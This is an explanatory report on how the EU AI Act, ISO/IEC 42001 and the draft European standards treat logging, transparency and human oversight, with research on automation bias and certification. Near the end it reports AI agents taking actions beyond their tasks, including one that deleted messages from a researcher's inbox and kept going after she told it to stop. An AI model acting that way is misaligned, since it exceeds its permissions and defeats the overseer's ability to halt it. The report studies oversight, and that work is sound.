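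The presumption extends only to the requirements that the cited standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. Providers can also comply without that standard by using a different one, a method of their own, or *common specifications*, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. For some biometric systems, however, Article 43 lets the provider assess its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

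The procedure may change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one on which the present system is based. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns complaints about how openly the standards bodies work, which are discussed in "Who writes the standards and who can read them".

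### What Articles 12, 13 and 14 require

**Article 12, on logging,** requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system could become dangerous or has changed substantially, and to monitor it in use. The article lists what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. The ranking firm would have to work out for itself that a useful log includes each applicant's rank, the model version, and any change a recruiter made.

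Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If an applicant complains after three months, the logs should therefore still exist. ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a minimum retention period for logs.

Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well the system performs for specific groups of people.

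In the firm's last test, the software shortlisted people with a career break at 82.5% of the rate of equally qualified people without one. ISO/IEC 42001 does not specifically require the firm to include that figure, although an employer would want it and the firm would struggle to argue that including it was inappropriate.

Article 13 covers information for deployers, so it does not require the firm to tell applicants anything. Other articles give applicants some rights to information. Article 26 requires an employer to inform applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the system's role if the resulting decision significantly affects them.

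**Article 14, on human oversight,** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds measures into the system, specifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. How much oversight is necessary depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

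- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in areas such as policing and border control.

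The German electrotechnical association VDE summarises one of these duties as the "prevention of automation bias" in *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Act only requires that overseers can remain aware of the bias. An on-screen warning might satisfy this wording without changing how anyone works. The recruiter in the earlier example could have read such a warning every morning and still rejected 600 applications in 40 minutes.

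Article 26 also places duties on the deployer, in this case the employer. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the system's instructions, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act therefore divides oversight between the provider, which can change the software, and the employer, which can change the recruiter's workload.

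### Why adoption by CEN was not enough

The European edition, EN ISO/IEC 42001, is not automatically a harmonised standard. It would become one only if CEN adopted it in response to a Commission request for that purpose, and it could give a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cited it.

An international standard can in principle serve this purpose. Agreements between CEN and ISO allow CEN to adopt ISO standards in full, and the European Commission prefers international standards where they fit the law. But it decided that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

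Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written policies and procedures for, among other things, complying with the Act, testing the system, managing data, monitoring the system after sale and reporting serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 touches on most of these subjects. However, it largely leaves the organisation to decide which laws apply and what to do about them, so an auditor could certify a company without checking it against each item in Article 17.

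### The dispute over whose risk is managed

A broader objection to the international standards concerns whom they protect. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. The Act, by contrast, is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The brief's views are its authors' and not necessarily the Commission's.

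The definitions of risk give some support to the case for separate European standards. ISO/IEC 42001, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", an effect that can be positive or negative. If a firm enters a new market, the chance that sales will exceed its forecast is therefore a risk. The draft of EN 18286, the European quality management standard, published as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm means injury to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment, so unexpectedly good sales would not be a risk.

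Clause 6.1.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 considerably weakens the objection, because it requires an organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A firm that looked only at lawsuits and lost sales would breach the standard, so it is wrong to claim that ISO/IEC 42001 ignores harm to people.

However, the standard lets the organisation decide how much harm to accept. Suppose the ranking firm discovers that its software misreads foreign diplomas and wrongly rejects about 1,000 qualified applicants a year. The firm expects these errors to cost it €20,000 a year in complaints and lost customers, while a repair would cost €60,000. Clause 6.1.2 requires the firm to assess both its own losses and the effect on the applicants. If its own risk criteria allow this much harm, a manager can accept the risk and the firm can keep selling the software, unless a law or contract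 forbids it.

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to eliminate or reduce such risks through design as far as technically feasible. The repair is feasible, so the firm could not justify leaving the fault in place by showing that handling complaints costs less. The Act lets the provider judge first whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A public authority can disagree and order the firm to correct the software or take it off the market, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can at most withhold a certificate.

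ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation choose its own controls and exclude others in a statement of applicability, but the AI Act requires providers to comply with all of Articles 9 to 15 for every high-risk system.

The Joint Research Centre's paper also calls for European standards to focus on products, whereas the international ones focus on organisations. This is a good reason to write separate standards on logging and oversight, which are largely features of a system. It is a weaker reason to reject ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management, because Article 17 is about how an organisation works. The paper acknowledges that a European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

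A document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. This excludes ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, and it would exclude ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight if ISO and IEC publish it as planned. ISO/IEC 42001 is not excluded, because it contains requirements. The strongest argument against using it for the AI Act is that a company can meet all of those requirements while deciding for itself how much harm to other people is acceptable.

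### EN 18286, on quality management

CEN and CENELEC published a draft of EN 18286 for comment on 30 October 2025 and adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

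The public draft of EN 18286 defines *quality* as meeting the legal requirements, though the final wording may differ. In ISO 9001, quality also includes meeting customers' expectations. A hiring product that satisfies employers but treats applicants unlawfully could therefore meet part of ISO 9001's definition but would fail the draft's.

The provider "shall" determine which legal requirements apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. The strategy must cover each of the Act's essential requirements, including record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. The ranking firm could not omit oversight from this strategy, although it could omit it from its statement of applicability under ISO/IEC 42001.

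The draft does not specify what the oversight should consist of. For each essential requirement, the provider selects a cited standard, a common specification, another standard or a technical solution of its own. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors uses a method it developed internally after a detailed risk assessment.

Other clauses cover testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights. The annex is informative, so a provider could skip its procedures and still meet the standard. A note in the draft also suggests checking measures against such effects by consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions or asking independent experts, but the note uses "can", which makes these checks optional.

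A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on that work. An annex to the draft matches its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) advises companies to use this kind of mapping to connect their existing system to their duties under the Act. The ranking firm could probably keep much of its document control and staff training, but it would have to add procedures for incidents it must report by law and a strategy organised around the Act's articles.

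CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a practical framework for governing AI and demonstrating conformity. But the standard is about procedures, and a provider could have all of them in place and still sell a system that its overseers cannot stop in time. The citation of EN 18286 therefore creates no presumption that a product meets Articles 12, 13 or 14.

The presumption of conformity may not extend to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A copy of the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. The exact legal benefit to providers depends on the decision citing the standard and on the amended Act.

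### The drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight

Three drafts cover the subjects of Articles 12 to 14, which are logging, transparency and human oversight. Their numbers can be confusing because JTC 21 reorganised the series in 2026. In January, prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) covered all three subjects, and prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness. By July, each of the three subjects had its own part, as listed in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

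**prEN 18229-1 covers logging.** The Joint Research Centre thinks a logging standard should define the minimum information for every log, such as times, software versions, and users' actions and decisions. It thinks the standard should also require a plan for choosing which events to log, and for implementing and testing the logging. These proposals would address the gap in the X-ray example, where a log could follow the examples in ISO/IEC 42001 and still omit the result and the model version. ISO and IEC are working on a separate logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which European drafters plan to use as a supporting document.

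**prEN 18229-2 covers transparency.** A Joint Research Centre paper suggested building on the ISO/IEC taxonomy, now published as ISO/IEC 12792, if it covered risks to individuals and society well enough. The European standard would then add requirements on what information providers give deployers, and in what form.

**prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight.** According to StandICT.eu, a European initiative on technology standards, it includes both requirements and guidance and is meant mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. In February 2026, when human oversight was still in part 1, VDE expected the text to cover the link with risk management, technical measures in the system, measures for deployers, biometric identification and the contents of the instructions, including the skills overseers need. The later contents list also has a heading on reaction times.

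The most useful addition would be a test of whether oversight works. Researchers at the Joint Research Centre want providers to test how well oversight measures prevent or reduce risks, with human participants where necessary. For the ranking software, a provider might give 20 recruiters lists with planted errors and count how many they correct. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 has no such test. If the final European standard requires one, a provider will need evidence that people catch mistakes, not just a button they could press.

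AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little human involvement, will be a hard case for all three parts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the drafts treat agents as a legal category. It argues that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The paper bases its reasoning on the Act itself because the drafts are confidential and could not be quoted. Enrico Panai, who co-wrote the paper, is also listed as a convenor for the human oversight standard, so at least one person involved in writing that standard is familiar with the problem.

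In the July listing, all three parts were still under development. BSI released part 3 for public comment in Britain on 30 July (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the delayed drafts in the last quarter of 2026, using a shortened procedure (see "Who writes the standards and who can read them"). The Commission assesses standards for citation only after they are published, so none of the three drafts yet gives a presumption of conformity.

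### What each text demands

The table compares ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act and the European standards. The entries for EN 18286 are based on its public draft, and those for the prEN 18229 series describe expected contents.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, for high-risk systems | European standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human oversight** | No requirement and no control in Annex A; guidance in Annex B | Provider must make effective oversight possible, including ways to override and stop the system; deployer must assign competent people with authority | EN 18286: the compliance strategy must cover oversight. prEN 18229-3: how to choose, build in and possibly test oversight measures |
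| **Information for users** | "Necessary information", as determined by the organisation, if it selects control A.8.2 | Instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks, oversight measures and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups | EN 18286: the strategy must cover transparency. prEN 18229-2: what to tell deployers, and in what form |
| **Logs** | Organisation determines when to log, at least during use, if it selects control A.6.2.8; no fixed contents or retention period | Automatic logging of events relevant to risks and monitoring; retention for at least six months | EN 18286: the strategy must cover record-keeping. prEN 18229-1: probably minimum contents and a logging plan |
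| **Who can reject the result** | An auditor, if the organisation seeks a certificate | Public authorities, and an outside assessment body for some systems | Public authorities, which must rebut the presumption where a cited standard applies |
| **Legal force** | None by itself | Binding once the requirements apply | Voluntary; EN 18286 cited, prEN 18229 series not cited |

### When the requirements apply

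Articles 12 to 14 do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software for hiring, and from August 2027 to AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. Its recitals give the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures.

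The law firm Cuatrecasas sets out the new dates from the amended Article 113 in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services;
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk systems that are part of products covered by the safety laws in section A of Annex I.

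The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. For products in the second group, the Commission can also limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives people equal protection. Systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period under Article 111, which can end if their design changes significantly.

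The ranking firm has to be ready by 2 December 2027. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC finish the prEN 18229 series by the end of 2026 and the Commission takes as long again, the firm will have about eight months to apply the cited standards. If the series is finished much later, the firm will have to design its logs, instructions and oversight measures from the wording of the Act and be prepared to defend them to an authority.

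## What is known about oversight and certification in practice

Article 14 of the AI Act and the guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 both rely on people to notice when an AI system is wrong. Researchers have tested whether people do, usually by planting errors in a system's advice and counting how often people follow the wrong advice. There is much less research on whether a certificate changes what a company does.

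### How often people follow wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendation for each case or ignore it. Half received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

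According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second in 76.1%. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some may have avoided the errors by never looking at its advice.

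The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, and the course may have prevented some mistakes. But the doctors still made mistakes after 20 hours of training, which is more than many overseers will get.

Experience seems to help people resist wrong suggestions, though studies disagree on how much. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the correct next step for 84.0% of breast images when the AI's risk estimate was right, and for 67.3% when it was deliberately wrong. Advanced trainees' accuracy barely changed, while beginners' fell sharply. In an older study of 27 radiologists, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, even very experienced readers did much worse when the suggested category was wrong, with the share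 of mammograms they rated correctly falling from 82.3% to 45.5%. Among inexperienced readers, it fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

In the older study, the system's first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish its credibility. In ordinary work, a good system builds credibility the same way for months. Better models make fewer errors, so their supervisors also get less practice at finding them.

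### Bias that no single case reveals

Hiring is closer to the ranking software in earlier sections. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose whom to hire or lend money to, with or without advice from an AI system. One system, trained purely for accuracy, favoured men and Germans. Another was trained to be fair with respect to gender and nationality.

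Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that professionals followed an AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. The biased system therefore shifted their choices against women and Italians, despite their oversight. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

Factors other than inattention may also explain the result. In interviews, participants said they put their employer's interests before fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The task was also difficult. A doctor can sometimes tell from a patient's symptoms that a diagnosis is wrong, but a recruiter who sees one man ranked above one woman cannot tell whether the system is biased toward men, because he may be the better candidate. The bias shows up only across hundreds of rankings, so an override button on each one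 does little to correct it. Detecting it requires comparing the shortlisting rates of whole groups.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI models that preferred some racial groups, and concluded that the biased recommendations limited people's agency.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI, and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdworkers, who are paid to finish quickly, for tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. This suggests that people check more carefully when they know the subject and care about the result. The trial in Pakistan weakens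 that explanation, since its participants were doctors making diagnoses. However, their cases were on paper, so a mistake would not have harmed a patient.

### A warning that worked

General warnings may do little, but a more specific one helped in a later trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the advice's likely accuracy. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or quite large.

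The ratings came from three other language models made by different developers. The doctors made better decisions because the ratings showed them where to look, and this help depends on the three models not making the same mistake as the model they rated. If all three had agreed with a wrong diagnosis, the light would have been green and the doctor might have trusted the error more.

Given this result, a standard on oversight would probably achieve more by requiring suppliers to mark doubtful cases than by requiring a general warning about automation bias, though marking them would take suppliers more work.

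### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches, at opposite ends of a range, that an auditor or authority could use to find out whether a particular company's oversight works. An auditor can go through a checklist based on Article 14, or researchers can watch overseers at work and measure what they catch.

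The checklist questions below adapt examples from Langer and colleagues to the software that ranks job applicants. The experiments are examples of what a tester could do.

| Overseers must be able to | Checklist question | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Remain aware of automation bias | Has someone told the recruiters about it? | Do they follow fewer wrong rankings after the warning than before? |
| Understand the system's limits | Have they completed the training? | Can they pick out the kinds of application that the software misreads? |
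| Override the output | Can they change an applicant's rank? | How many planted errors do they correct, and how many correct rankings do they spoil? |
| Stop the system | Is there a stop button? | How long after a fault begins do they press it? |

A checklist is cheap, and two auditors will usually agree on whether a stop button exists. It is good for finding safeguards that are missing altogether. But a company can answer yes to all four questions on it while its recruiters reject 600 applications in 40 minutes, which is too fast to review each one properly.

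More detailed checklists do not entirely solve this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) breaks Article 14 down into many questions for recruitment systems. Some are easy to verify, such as whether overseers can adjust rankings outside predefined exceptional cases. Another is whether the user interface is designed to reduce automation bias. Its designers will naturally believe it is, but only an experiment could show whether they are right.

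Experiments require expertise and a lot of data. Suppose recruiters correct 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 86%. If they correct 140 of 200, the range narrows to 63% to 76%. A large bank could afford the bigger test, but the forty-person firm that makes the software might not. Results from the firm's test also might not apply to every employer that buys the product. Langer and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

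The number of errors caught is not enough to judge oversight, because overseers can also introduce errors. For example, hiring software might process 1,000 applications and get 50 wrong. If recruiters correct 60% of those errors but also wrongly change 4% of the 950 correct results, they fix 30 mistakes and add 38. The final list then has 58 mistakes, eight more than if nobody had checked it, yet a company that reported only the 60% would appear to have useful oversight.

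Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The 20 researchers, from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, also warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, so they take the blame for decisions they could not realistically have changed.

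Tests with planted errors can make errors far more common than they would normally be at work. In both trials with doctors, half of the cases offered to the test group contained a planted error. A recruiter who has seen 300 sensible rankings in a row may not look closely at the next. A more realistic test would hide a few errors in ordinary work over several months, with safeguards to remove them before they affect a real applicant.

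Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, using an experiment where the checklist result is not clear enough. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases, since a checklist full of confident answers looks clear. The severity of possible harm would be a better reason to require an experiment. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if the company explains afterwards why it was the best one available. The planned European standard on oversight could prevent this if it requires tests with people.

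### Whether certification changes conduct

There is very little direct evidence on ISO/IEC 42001. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two studies, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, that report greater resilience, a better reputation and more customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. A company can improve its reputation and gain customers' trust without its AI system making fewer mistakes.

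A stronger study would follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones for several years and compare how often their systems harmed people. This would be difficult because sellers estimate that there are only a few hundred certificates, and companies rarely publish their error rates.

Older management standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality (1987) and ISO 14001 on environmental management (1996), have a longer record. In a 2010 article in *Management Science*, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, almost 1,000 in total. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

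In a 2005 study of more than 3,700 American facilities, Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that joining the ISO 14001 programme improved compliance with government regulations. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for AI, because it concerns a company's duty to the public as well as its own success.

Other research found a gap between certification and daily work. In a 2007 article on whether ISO 14001 was a "rational myth", Olivier Boiral examined nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adoption was often ceremonial. Staff kept up the documents and prepared for audits, but the system was only loosely connected to how they did their jobs.

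These findings are compatible, because certification can improve the average company even if some certified companies do little more than paperwork. None of the studies assigned certificates at random, so part of the improvement may reflect which companies seek certification, even after the researchers adjusted for known differences.

The results carry over to AI only in part. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same layout as the two older standards and relies on the same kind of audit, so ceremonial adoption is just as possible. The improvements are less certain. A factory's customers send back faulty parts, and environmental inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney, which gives managers reasons to use their systems properly between audits. An employer who buys hiring software may be satisfied with it, while the vendor doesn't see the applicants it treats badly. AI products also tend to change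 more between audits than production lines do.

### Scoring an audit by its strength

An audit could record how strong the evidence behind each answer was, even if the certificate gives little information about the system. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI systems that control machines, such as vehicles and robots. It splits clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. For each question, an assessor first decides whether the organisation conforms, as in an ordinary audit. The assessor then links the answer to the part of the system it concerns, such as the sensors, the decision-making software or the human supervisors, and scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five scales. These cover whether the organisation can trace the practice, carries it out, monitors it, improves it and connects it with other parts of the system. Fixed rules then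 set a target based on the danger involved and recommend an action.

The researchers tried this on Meridian Robotics, a fictional mobile robot operator for which they wrote a full set of records. Meridian had an independent emergency stop and tested stopping distances. However, it did not monitor how its AI models performed in service and had no defined procedures for human oversight or remote operation. Its management system also did not cover the network that carried its stop messages.

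Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 90%. Only 49 of those 143 answers (34%) had strong evidence of monitoring, improvement and connection with other parts. The researchers chose the cut-off for "strong" themselves, and other reasonable cut-offs gave shares from 22% to 46%.

Meridian is an invented company, so these percentages cannot show how common weak evidence is among real ones. It also could not be certified until a certification body had verified that it had corrected its seven major nonconformities. The breakdown of the questions may be more useful. Of the 159 questions, 127 concerned the organisation as a whole and only 32 concerned a particular layer of the system, including its human supervisors. An auditor who gave every question equal time would spend about four-fifths of the audit on governance.

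### Looking back at the Cruise accident

Surve and colleagues also applied the method to an accident in October 2023, when another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then carried out a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre finished. Investigators later criticised how Cruise communicated about the accident.

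The public record was enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities. They fell mainly into four areas:

- the sensing system lost track of where the pedestrian was;
- the control software chose to move when it should have stayed still;
- the remote staff may have lacked the time, authority and technical means to prevent the movement;
- managers had problems with disclosure, escalation and review.

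CEDAR-42001 assigns the faulty manoeuvre to the control software and the poor disclosure to management, so different people have to fix them. An ordinary list of nonconformities could grade both as "major" without separating them in this way. For the remote staff, CEDAR-42001 recommends measures such as a hold state, in which the vehicle stays still until someone confirms that it can move. This would give them more time, as a larger tank would at the waterworks described earlier. Training them to react faster would hardly have helped if the manoeuvre was over in seconds.

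The exercise does not show that ISO/IEC 42001 would have prevented the accident. ISO and IEC published the standard two months later. Cruise's internal records were not available for the other 108 questions. Accident reports concentrate on failures, so a score of 50 out of 51 was almost inevitable. Surve and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same documents to score the company and to interpret the scores. They have not tested whether two assessors would agree. In a fairer trial, assessors would score several operators in advance and then check whether those with low scores had more accidents.

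### Testing an emotion-recognition system

CEDAR-42001 starts from an organisation's records, whereas Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) started from the system itself in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They assessed software that recognises emotions in faces, built for an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's expression. Emotion recognition is high-risk under the AI Act. Since ISO/IEC 42001 has no technical criteria for a single system, they used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, with assessment questions on six subjects.

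The researchers rebuilt the software because the original was no longer in development. It classified emotions as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and was right 54% of the time, about twice as often as random guessing. The existing documents reported its accuracy but not its confidence in each answer. When the researchers tested this, its average confidence was only about 27%, compared with 25% if it had rated all four emotions equally likely.

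An overseer can use confidence scores to choose which results to check. If every score is close to 27%, the overseer has to check all the results or pick at random. The researchers did not assess this effect on oversight. A document review would not have revealed the problem, because the documents did not contain the figure.

Autischer and colleagues then retrained the system with more varied data and a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. They count both as improvements, and the system passed their assessment. But average confidence was 11 percentage points higher than accuracy, so the system was overconfident, and an overseer who trusted its confidence scores would miss some errors.

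The system also passed although it was right for only 46% of faces aged 70 or over. The researchers could not find more training data for this group and did not consider older people the installation's main audience, but they noted that other uses would require a solution. Their judgement is sensible for an art installation, but the same people built the system and decided that its weakness was acceptable, which ISO/IEC 42001 would also have allowed.

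The assessment provides good evidence that testing finds faults that are not apparent from documents. It covered reliability and fairness but left out the catalogue's section on autonomy and control, so it provides no evidence about whether a person could supervise the system.

### When agents act faster than people can review

In all the experiments above, a person received one recommendation at a time and could think before acting on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three models of oversight: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and steps in when necessary, and a human "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. It observes that all three were designed for systems that give their output to a person. An AI agent instead acts directly, for example by sending an email, making a payment or deleting a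 file.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people supervise an AI agent. In a simulated day, 113 people from outside the software industry oversaw an agent that handled email and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond those tasks. One group reviewed every action. A second saw only the actions an AI reviewer passed on. A third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

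| | Approve every action | AI reviewer first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval, on average | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| Unnecessary actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unnecessary actions stopped overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Total time spent on decisions, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The AI reviewer flagged all seven unnecessary actions, and people then approved almost half of them. Those who wrote their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then usually said yes. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

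Participants probably approved some unnecessary actions out of generosity rather than carelessness. Most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was unrequested but does little harm. Excluding that call, people who reviewed each action still let through 32% of the unnecessary ones. No one's real money or messages were at stake. Yan also added some participants to the group with rules without random assignment, so the comparison with that group is less reliable than the others.

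Participants who approved every action took about eight seconds on each. If a company had 50 agents that each acted every ten seconds, they would carry out 144,000 actions in an eight-hour shift. Approving them at eight seconds each would take 40 people working without a break.

The company would more likely use an AI reviewer. Suppose 720 of the actions are unnecessary, and the reviewer passes 1,440 actions to a person, including 90% of the unnecessary ones. One employee could review them in a little over three hours. If she stopped 60% of the unnecessary actions she saw, she would block 389. The other 331, nearly half of the total, would still go ahead, even though the workload is manageable and someone is formally in charge.

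The standards' wording allows such arrangements but does not specify when they are good enough. Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 advises organisations to decide which stages need human oversight, so they could choose to review a sample or only the exceptions. An AI reviewer can be a controller under ISO/IEC TS 8200, although its review does not count as human oversight. Outside biometric identification, Article 14 does not require people to approve individual outputs. None of these texts limits how many agents one person can supervise.

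For agents, firm limits set in advance look more promising than additional requests for approval. In Yan's experiment, the "never" rules blocked 31 unnecessary actions without requiring anyone's attention, but participants chose "never" for only 16 of 140 rules. Such limits also depend on software that recognises what an action does. When Yan tested a language model for this purpose, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked.

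A written instruction is even weaker. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A limit outside the agent's control would have been safer, such as an email account that lets it move messages to a folder but not delete them. Someone at the company could then review that folder daily, while the messages can still be restored.

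## Who writes the standards and who can read them

JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts standards for the AI Act, will largely decide whether a European standard on human oversight requires tests with people. Neither organisation publishes a list of the committee's members. Critics say that industry holds too many seats, that a technical committee should not settle questions about fundamental rights, and that the public has to pay to read much of what the committee writes.

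### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, made its own list of people involved in JTC 21, mainly by searching LinkedIn. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identifies 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
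| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55% of the members counted. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each at Microsoft and IBM. Another four worked for Huawei. The group could not confirm every name, and some members do not mention the committee online. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership, so the count may overstate their share.

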